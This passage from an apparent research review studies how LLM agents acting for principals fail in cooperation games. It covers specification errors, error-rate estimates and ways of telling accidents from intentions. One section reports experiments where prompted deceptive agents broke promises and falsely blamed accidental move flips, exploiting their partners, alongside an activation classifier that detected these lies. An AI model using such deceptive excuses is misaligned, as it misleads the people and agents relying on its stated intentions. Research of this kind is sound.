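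A principal would have trouble finding these faults by asking the models questions. In separate calls, all five models answered every question about the rules correctly. Qwen correctly said in 29 of 30 answers that a player who pays nothing can expect 4 units at a 90 per cent risk if the group fails. Yet in all 30 answers to another question, it said that paying nothing was better on average than a certain 20 units. In the game, it paid 2 units a round for nine rounds, which matched neither answer. Claude and Gemini nearly always identified the better plan, but they paid about the same at low and high risk.

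Watching a few complete games would reveal Qwen's fault quickly, provided that the partners did not pay enough to hide it.

### One faulty agent in a group

The mixed groups show how much damage a single Qwen agent does. The table covers risks of 10, 50 and 90 per cent:

| Other model | Six of this model | Five of this model, one Qwen | One of this model, five Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 100% | 11 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
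| GPT-5.6 Luna | 78% | 9 of 30 | 1 of 30 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 30 of 30 | 7 of 30 |
| Grok 4.20 | 100% | 30 of 30 | 25 of 30 |

Five Gemini agents contribute 100 units in total, so if the Qwen agent contributes 18, the fund ends at 118, short of the target. Five Claude agents contribute about 21 units each, or about 105 in total, so their group reaches the target even if Qwen contributes only 18.

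In the earlier calculations, a small margin protected a group against occasional slips but not against an agent that always contributes 0. Qwen errs as regularly as an agent with a wrong setting, but a small margin can absorb its error because the shortfall is only 2 units per game. The size of the shortfall matters here rather than when the error enters. Six copies of Qwen together fall 12 units short, so a margin that covers only one copy is too small for the group.

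Claude's margin costs each principal about 1 unit, while Grok's costs about 15. At a 90 per cent risk, groups of six Grok agents always reached the target but kept only 2.6 units per agent on average, compared with an expected 2.2 for groups of six Qwen agents, which never reached it.

Qwen was in 323 of the 385 mixed groups that missed their target. If it had paid 2 in every group where it paid nothing in round ten, with all other payments unchanged, 298 of those 323 groups would have succeeded. Everyone pays at the same time, so no partner could have reacted to the change within that round. But an actual fix, such as a new prompt, might also change what Qwen pays in earlier rounds.

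Qwen's fault caused failure more often in some groups than in others. Qwen made the group fail in 47 of 50 games with five scripted partners that always contributed 2. It caused only 19 failures in 30 mixed games with Gemini agents, which behave almost exactly like the scripted partners. Qwen always had the first seat in the scripted games but not in the mixed ones, which may have made a difference. A failure rate measured in one setting may therefore not hold in a seemingly equivalent one.

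### Copies that make the same sensible choice

Copies of a model can also fail as a group when each copy's move looks reasonable. GPT-5.6 Luna missed the target in 23 of 100 games at positive risk, and in all 23 its group had kept up with the fair pace for nine rounds. Luna mostly skipped the last payment when that payment was not needed.

Suppose the fund holds 110 units after nine rounds. If five agents pay 2 each, it reaches 120, so the sixth can safely pay nothing. But all six agents see the same history and can draw the same conclusion. If two of them pay nothing, the fund ends at 118, short of 120.

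A margin of extra payments may protect a group less well if its members can see it. Groups of six Luna agents succeeded 78 per cent of the time, but groups of five Luna agents and one Claude agent succeeded only 53 per cent of the time, although Claude usually pays more than its share. This is probably because Claude's extra payments led several Luna agents to skip the same round. The experiment did not test this explanation, and the mixed groups played only 30 games.

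Several models also paid less when their partners were generous. When grouped with five Grok agents, a Luna agent paid 10.5 units on average, a Gemini agent 14.6 and a Claude agent 16.1. Those groups could still fill the fund despite the lower payments. Gemini and Claude mostly stopped paying once the fund was full, while Luna paid less from the start.

Principals who compare their agents' earnings may keep the faulty one, because the agent that contributes least in a group can expect to end up with the most. Huynh and colleagues simulated populations that copy whichever model earns more. When the population was a single group of six, Qwen had the largest long-run share at every risk level tested. At 90 per cent risk, the population reached the target 47 per cent of the time, compared with 76 per cent if the models were picked at random.

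In a population of 30 that formed random groups, Gemini agents replaced almost all the others when the risk was 50 or 90 per cent. They earned more on average because many of their groups did not include Qwen. Someone choosing an agent should therefore compare results across many groups, because within a single group the agent that contributes less earns more.

### How wording changes the fault

The prompt works much like the configuration form in the delegation experiments, except that the principal cannot see which words correspond to which moves. Qwen's last-round fault varied widely with the wording. The table pools games at risks of 10 and 90 per cent:

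| Prompt | Qwen agents that paid nothing in round ten |
|---|---|
| Original | 97% |
| Original, second run | 92% |
| First rewording | 57% |
| Second rewording | 100% |
| No mention of an equal split | 41% |
| Neutral wording | 93% |
| Neutral wording, goal stated | 100% |

The two rewordings kept every rule and changed only the phrasing. A principal could reasonably consider them the same instructions, yet the fault was much less common under one than under the other.

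The failure rate alone is a poor guide to how well the principals do. The original prompt mentioned that the target was "an average of 2 per player per round" and gave paying 2 every round as an example. Without these hints about an equal split, Qwen's groups reached the target in all 30 games instead of none. But its agents paid 34.8 units each instead of 18.4, so the average expected payoff for their principals fell from 10.8 to 5.2.

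An omission from the prompt can have a similar effect. The original prompt did not give the agent a goal, and all the models except Luna paid about their usual amount even at zero risk, when a payment benefits nobody. Paying is a mistake in that case if the principal wants to keep the money, but the prompt did not include that goal.

Huynh and colleagues first replaced phrases such as "climate account" and "disaster" with neutral ones, which made little difference. They then added an opening paragraph saying that only the agent's own final cash mattered. At zero risk, this lowered average payments from 18.0 to 0.3 for Claude, from 19.9 to 1.4 for Gemini and from 18.1 to 4.8 for Qwen, but Grok still paid an average of 36.7.

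Stating the goal did not make the agents respond well to risk in general. At a 10 per cent risk, a group does best if nobody pays, but Claude and Gemini still paid about 20 units each. At 90 per cent, where the target is worth reaching, stating the goal lowered Qwen's payment from 18.6 to 10.1. Only Luna moved in the right direction at both levels, paying 7.7 at the low risk and 20.1 at the high risk. A principal who tested the new prompt only at zero risk would have seen Qwen improve and missed the harm at high risk.

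These changes in wording are specification errors if they produce an agent the principal did not want. Unlike a wrong number in a box, such an error may be impossible to find by reading the prompt, because the prompt contains no instruction for Qwen to skip the last round. To find it, the principal has to run games with the exact prompt and model the agent will use.

### What an estimated error rate measures

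Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, estimated how often language models depart from simple strategies. Four of their five models also appeared in the fund experiment, and the fifth, GPT-5.4 Nano, replaced Luna. Each model played ten-round prisoner's dilemmas against itself, for a total of 10,000 games and 200,000 decisions. The prompts were in five languages and told each agent that it was either cooperative or selfish.

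The researchers compared each agent's ten moves with four strategies: always-cooperate, always-defect, tit-for-tat and win-stay-lose-shift. They then calculated the fraction of moves that differed from the closest strategy. This fraction averaged 0.073 for Grok, 0.074 for Qwen, 0.108 for Gemini, 0.207 for Claude and 0.212 for GPT-5.4 Nano.

These rates count departures from a strategy, which can be deliberate as well as accidental. They would be alarming if they measured only accidental moves, since always-defect won half the runs in Ioannou's simulations when about 5 per cent of moves went wrong. But an agent that cooperates for nine rounds and then defects because the game is about to end has a rate of 0.1 without making a mistake. An agent that follows generous tit-for-tat perfectly, punishing some defections and forgiving others, fits none of the four strategies. Misreading a move can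 also produce a departure, and the count does not distinguish this from making a wrong move.

The method can also make play look more orderly than it is. It picks the closest strategy after the game, so even random moves fit one of the strategies fairly well. By a rough calculation, two players who chose their moves by coin toss would have a rate of about 0.33, not 0.5. Claude's rate of 0.207 is therefore closer to random play than it first appears.

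A low estimated rate of error per move does not show that an agent follows its principal's instructions. Qwen had one of the lowest rates. Qwen and Grok made the same move in all ten rounds in about 60 per cent of their games, and such games count as having no departures. Yet Qwen cooperated in 80 per cent of its moves when the prompt described it as selfish and in only 7 per cent when the prompt described it as cooperative. This reversal is a specification error, and it may have arisen because the prompt presented the game as a criminal interrogation, so that "cooperative" could mean helping the police rather than the partner.

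Han and colleagues warn against overinterpreting the rates and use them mainly to choose noise levels for an evolutionary model. They would ordinarily have used a noise level of 5 per cent, but the rates for Claude and GPT-5.4 Nano are a reason to try 20 per cent as well. We cannot tell from the rates what proportion of the departures were accidents.

In all five models, an agent's own last move predicted its next move better than its partner's last move did, though only narrowly for Claude. If an agent tends to repeat its last move, one accidental defection could turn into several. Grok's repeated opening payments in the fund game fit this pattern. But the estimates pool agents with opposite instructions, and a mix of agents that always cooperate and agents that always defect would produce the same result even if no move influenced the next.

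### Small changes of specification in two-player games

In their main experiment, Han and colleagues multiplied every payoff in the game by the same number, which, like switching from pounds to pence, leaves the incentives unchanged. Cooperation still varied between scales, by 8 percentage points for Claude and 64 for Grok. With English prompts, Grok cooperated in 14 per cent of moves when the largest penalty was 0.1 and in all of them when it was 10,000. A principal could therefore change an agent's strategy without realising it by choosing different units.

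*The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* examines whether interaction between agents makes such effects larger or smaller. It uses a ten-round prisoner's dilemma and varies the format of an agent's persona (the description of the character it should play) but not its content. In one set of games, each model faced four fixed opponents: tit-for-tat, always-cooperate, always-defect and a player that moved at random. In another, two copies of the model played each other. Each condition had 30 games.

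When two copies of GPT-5.2 played each other, changing the persona from a plain to a descriptive format reduced cooperation from 98.2 to 23.0 per cent, and each agent lost about 1.5 points per round. Against the fixed opponents, the same change in format changed cooperation by only 27 percentage points on average. Interaction between the two copies therefore added 48 percentage points to the effect. It added 46 percentage points for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 29 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but reduced the effect by 9 for DeepSeek-V3.2.

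These figures mix the effect of interaction with that of a shared fault, because both players get the new format when two copies play each other, but only one does against a fixed opponent. Three of the four fixed opponents also ignore the model's moves, so only tit-for-tat can respond when those moves change. Giving the new format to just one of the two copies would show how much of the increase comes from their reactions to each other. The comparison still fits the common situation in which one supplier changes a template that many principals use.

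The study also changed how the game was framed and how the agents' memory of past rounds was presented. The memory was either a table or a narrative, with or without summary statistics. The table below gives the largest difference in cooperation between any two versions, in percentage points, when two copies played each other:

| What changed | GPT-5.2 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
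|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persona format | 75.2 | 77.7 | 36.0 | 7.7 |
| Framing of the game | 19.3 | 3.3 | 9.0 | 8.8 |
| Memory format | 6.2 | 2.7 | 13.8 | 1.0 |

The effect of memory format was statistically significant only for GPT-5.2, where it was less than a tenth as large as the effect of persona format. Gemini's estimate of 13.8 was larger but too uncertain to rule out chance. The researchers compared fixed opponents with copies only for persona format, so it is unknown whether interaction amplifies the effect of memory format. This is worth testing because a badly presented history could make an agent misread its partner's moves in every round.

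## Telling an accident from an intention

The error rates that Han and colleagues estimated mix accidental departures with deliberate ones, and an agent whose partner has just defected also has difficulty telling them apart. Forgiving the partner helps after an accident but not when the partner is permanently faulty or hostile. A single defection looks the same in both cases, so the agent needs further evidence, such as the partner's later moves, a record of the move the partner intended, or a message.

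### What repeated defections show

Suppose errors reverse 10 per cent of moves, and Ann thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that Bob launched a permanent defector by mistake. Otherwise, his delegate is set to cooperate for as long as hers does. A faulty delegate would defect in 90 per cent of rounds and a sound one in 10 per cent, so each defection multiplies the odds of a fault by nine. The odds start at 5 to 95, or about 0.05, and rise to 0.47 after one defection and 4.3 after two. Each cooperative move divides them by nine.

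The table converts these odds into the probability that Bob's delegate is faulty, and adds two other error rates:

| Defections in a row | 1% of moves flipped | 10% of moves flipped | 25% of moves flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| One | 84% | 32% | 14% |
| Two | 99.8% | 81% | 32% |
| Three | Almost 100% | 97% | 59% |

The first defection is more likely to be an accident only if a flipped move is more probable than a faulty launch. When accidents are rare, even one defection is strong evidence of a faulty launch.

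These figures assume that Ann's delegate keeps cooperating while it gathers evidence. If it retaliates, even a sound tit-for-tat delegate will retaliate too, so the next defection by Bob's delegate is little evidence of which kind of delegate he launched.

An agent usually loses little by waiting. After two defections at the 10 per cent error rate, Ann is 81 per cent sure of a fault. If she is right, she loses 1 point by cooperating once more. If she is wrong and defects from now on, she gains 2 points at first but loses 2 in every round after that. If we ignore further accidents, cooperating once more is worthwhile when more than four rounds remain.

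### A program that waits before judging

*Is it Accidental or Intentional?* (Au and Nau, 2006) describes a program called the Derived Belief Strategy (DBS) that applies this kind of patience. The idea comes from a First World War story. After a salvo landed during an informal truce, a German soldier climbed onto his parapet, apologised to the British and blamed the Prussian artillery. The British had reason to believe him because the German infantry had kept the peace until then.

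DBS judges each surprising move against the partner's past behaviour:

1. It notes how the partner responds to each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. If the partner gives the same response several times running, DBS treats it as a firm rule.
2. When a move breaks a rule, DBS keeps the rule for the time being and starts counting violations.
3. If the partner follows the rule the next time it applies, the count returns to zero and DBS treats the violation as noise.
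4. If the count passes a threshold, DBS concludes that the partner has changed and begins to learn new rules.

The best version gave up on its partner after four violations in a row. When 10 per cent of moves are flipped by accident, a 200-round game has an 84 per cent chance of containing two flips in a row but only a 1.8 per cent chance of containing four, so a program that gave up after two would often do so by mistake.

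In a 2005 tournament with these settings and 165 programs, DBS came third. The two programs above it each had a team of companion programs designed to give them points. Tit-for-two-tats came 30th and tit-for-tat 33rd.

Against programs outside such teams, DBS and its partner both cooperated in 54 per cent of rounds, about as often as with tit-for-two-tats (55 per cent) and much more often than with tit-for-tat (33 per cent). DBS cooperated while its partner defected in only 15 per cent of rounds, compared with 20 per cent for each of the other two.

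The method depends on partners having regular habits, which are common in the prisoner's dilemma. It worked less reliably in two other games. *Symbolic noise detection in the noisy iterated chicken game* (2007) reports that the method identified and corrected noise with 71 per cent accuracy in chicken, where mutual defection is the worst outcome, and 59 per cent in the battle of the sexes, where players want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes.

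Au and Nau also point out that a "hypocrite" could exploit DBS by playing tit-for-tat and occasionally defecting on purpose. Suppose a partner has a 10 per cent error rate and also chooses to defect in 5 per cent of rounds. Over 200 rounds of otherwise steady cooperation, it would defect about 28 times, compared with about 20 for an honest partner. The number of accidents varies so much that an observer who treated 24 or more defections as evidence of cheating would accuse an honest partner about one time in five and miss the hypocrite about as often.

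### When both agents infer intentions

DBS mostly played against programs with simpler rules. *Intention Inference Under Execution Noise* (Mahadew and Shock, 2026) studied games in which both players try to work out what the other meant. The agents know the error rate and estimate, after each round, how likely the partner was to have intended its move. They also learn how the partner tends to respond, and they choose moves partly to earn points and partly to reduce their uncertainty. A second type of agent learns in the same way but assumes every move was intended.

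In preliminary runs of 1,000 rounds with 5 per cent of moves flipped, two agents that inferred intentions both cooperated in 82 per cent of rounds, compared with 64 per cent for two agents that did not infer intentions. With 15 per cent of moves flipped, the inferring agents both cooperated in 37 per cent of rounds, compared with 46 per cent for the others.

The same collapse occurred in the main runs, which lasted 5,000 rounds each. The table gives the agents' belief, at round 500, that a partner who had been cooperating would intend to cooperate again. It then gives the probability that the partner would do so five rounds in a row, which is how far ahead the agents planned.

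| Moves flipped | Belief for one round | Belief for five rounds | Both cooperated | Both would cooperate if neither ever meant to defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.95 | 0.79 | 80% | 90% |
| 10% | 0.91 | 0.61 | 60% | 81% |
| 15% | 0.76 | 0.26 | 25% | 72% |

Mahadew and Shock argue that the agents could still recognise accidents when cooperation collapsed. At all three error rates, the evidence favoured an accidental explanation for up to two defections in five rounds. Even at a 15 per cent error rate, a partner who always meant to cooperate would defect more than twice in five rounds less than 3 per cent of the time.

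Accidents were no longer the only defections. Once noise led one agent to defect on purpose, the other correctly inferred hostility and retaliated. Both then learned to expect less cooperation, which made the next retaliation more likely, so two agents could end up in a feud even though their inferences were mostly right.

This account fits the finding that cooperation did not suddenly collapse against tit-for-tat, which never changes its rule. The close match between the five-round beliefs and actual cooperation is weaker support, because it covers only three error rates and because the agents formed those beliefs partly from earlier defections. Low belief may therefore be a result of the collapse as well as a cause.

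How often the agents revised their view of their partner mattered more than whether they inferred intentions. In the preliminary runs at a 5 per cent error rate, agents that inferred intentions cooperated in 82 per cent of rounds when they revised this view every 50 rounds, but in 16 per cent when they revised it every five. Frequent revision let a few unlucky rounds damage the partner's reputation before the agents had better evidence.

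### Old defections in a long record

Many language models cooperate less when they can see a longer record of past rounds, even though a longer record should make it easier to recognise an isolated accident. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had copies of seven models play four social dilemmas for up to 500 rounds, and varied how many past rounds each agent could see. Cooperation fell as the record grew longer in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game.

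The amount of history shown had a large effect on some models and none on others. In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated in 92 per cent of moves when shown two past rounds and 21 per cent when shown 80. Five of the other six models cooperated almost all the time with either amount.

To separate the effect of the record's length from that of its content, the researchers showed agents 80 rounds of a trust game but replaced all but the latest two with invented rounds of mutual cooperation. This restored much of the lost cooperation in all five models. The old defections had hindered recovery because each one stayed in the prompt for 80 rounds and gave the agent a reason to defect again.

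The experimenters did not flip any moves, so these defections were the models' own choices. But a defection caused by a fault would look the same in the record and stay there just as long. Hiding old rounds would help a pair recover from an accident, but it would also protect a hostile partner.

### Making intentions visible

An agent would not have to infer its partner's intention if it could see the intended move next to the actual one. Rand, Fudenberg and Dreber (2015) studied this situation with people in *It's the thought that counts*. They used the same rules and error rate (one move in eight) as in their earlier experiment, but showed participants both the move their partner chose and the move the computer carried out.

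The researchers compared these games with ones in which intentions stayed hidden and ones without errors, 338 participants in all. With the benefit of cooperation set at either 3 or 8 points, people cooperated this often over the last four games of each session:

| Benefit to the partner | Errors, intentions hidden | Errors, intentions visible | No errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 32% | 60% | 49% |
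| 8 points | 59% | 75% | 78% |

Making intentions visible restored cooperation to roughly its level in games without errors. The comparison is imperfect because three of the six sets of games came from the earlier experiment, but the differences between hidden and visible intentions are large and statistically significant at both benefit levels.

Most participants judged their partner by intention. When a partner's intended and actual moves differed, participants' next move matched the intended one 82 per cent of the time. Some also took outcomes into account, in ways that depended on the benefit of cooperation. When the benefit was low, an estimated 15 per cent used a punitive strategy that counted accidental defections against the partner. When it was high, an estimated 19 per cent used a tolerant version of tit-for-tat, which retaliated only if the partner had both meant to defect and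 actually defected.

People also used simpler strategies when they could see intentions. At the higher benefit, 81 per cent of the cooperative strategies depended on at most the previous round, compared with 43 per cent when intentions were hidden. Rand and colleagues conclude that people in the earlier experiment looked further back partly to work out what the other player had meant.

Over a session, people also learned to open new games by cooperating more often when intentions were visible, but not when they were hidden. At the higher benefit, an estimated 10 per cent of people always defected when intentions were visible, compared with 23 per cent when they were hidden.

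### When players can only describe their intentions

The computer guaranteed that the intentions in that experiment were true. In *I'm just a soul whose intentions are good* (Arechar, Dreber and colleagues, 2017), players stated their intended moves themselves and could lie. Most messages were honest, although most participants lied at least once. Communication increased cooperation when the returns to cooperating were high but reduced it when they were low. Arechar and colleagues conclude that such messages help only where players already have a selfish reason to cooperate. Verified intentions in the earlier experiment had raised cooperation even at the lower benefit.

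In another experiment with noisy repeated games, the economist Sebastian Fehrler and colleagues found that cooperation was stable only when people could communicate before every round, which made them more lenient and forgiving.

*Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* tests messages between copies of Gemma-3-12B, a small open model from Google, in its 30-round prisoner's dilemma with 10 per cent of moves flipped. In some games, each agent could send its partner one sentence per round. The prompt made an agent neutral, benevolent (caring about its partner's payoff as much as its own) or deceptive (putting its own payoff first, with permission to mislead).

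After mutual defection, messages raised a neutral agent's chance of returning to cooperation from 0.09 to 0.22. If that chance stayed the same from round to round, the average wait would fall from about 11 rounds to between four and five. That is still slower than win-stay, lose-shift, which returns after one round. In one game, both agents had defected in rounds 16 and 17 when one wrote that it was defecting but hoped both could cooperate from then on. Both cooperated in round 18.

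Some deceptive agents used the same kind of message to present a deliberate defection as an accident. Deceptive agents broke 84 per cent of their promises to cooperate, compared with about 1 per cent for neutral agents and none for benevolent ones. In more than 1,200 rounds, a deceptive agent promised cooperation but planned to defect, while in just 25 it meant to keep its promise and the move flipped. If deceptive agents had blamed an accident in all of these rounds, the excuse would have been true about 2 per cent of the time.

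The agents' written reasoning did not reveal these lies, but a simple classifier that read their internal activations as they declared their moves separated planned defections from accidents perfectly. The classifier may have detected little more than the word the model was about to write. The agent also stated its chosen move in plain text before any flip, so a log of that text would reveal the same intention without access to the model's internals, though the partner would need a way to verify that nobody had altered the log.

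### Deception in a group

Lying did not pay for long in the two-player game, because a partner could stop cooperating. In simulated populations where better-paid types spread, communication drove the deceptive agents out. The same study found the reverse in a public good game, where four agents each choose between harvesting apples and cleaning up waste. Cleaning earns nothing, but the apple supply shrinks unless at least two agents clean in a typical round. These are the average payoffs per round with one deceptive agent in the group:

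| The other three agents | Deceptive agent, no messages | Deceptive agent, messages | Each of the others, no messages | Each of the others, messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolent | 3.76 | 7.13 | 2.14 | 1.38 |
| Neutral | 3.92 | 7.87 | 2.03 | 1.21 |

Messages nearly doubled the deceptive agent's payoff and lowered everyone else's. In 43 per cent of the rounds in which it harvested, it had promised to clean. The others cleaned more often than they did without messages, so the supply held up and the deceptive agent took most of the harvest.

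The others could see from the record who had cleaned in each round, but identifying a bad intention is useful only if the agent can act on it. They could not punish the liar without also punishing one another, because waste reduces the harvest for all four.

### An apology that costs something

An agent can also apologise by giving something up, much as a contrite player does by accepting retaliation. Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026) tried this in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, using agents based on Google's Gemini Pro. The agents played two competing producers who each choose how much to produce, and the unit price is 15 minus their combined output. They had settled on 3.75 units each, which maximises their joint profit.

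In round six, the researchers forced one agent to produce 5.625 units, and the other agent retaliated by producing 5. The researchers then cut the first agent's output to 2.5, and the other agent immediately returned to 3.75. This is a single demonstration without a comparison, so returning the first agent to 3.75 might have worked just as well.

The deeper cut would still be harder to abuse than a message. An agent that produces 5.625 units against a cooperating partner earns 31.6 points instead of 28.1, a gain of 3.5. Apologising by producing 2.5 units then earns it 21.9 points if the partner has already returned to 3.75 units, and less if the partner is still retaliating. That is at least 6.2 points below the 28.1 from cooperating, so the agent could not profit by passing off deliberate betrayals as accidents.
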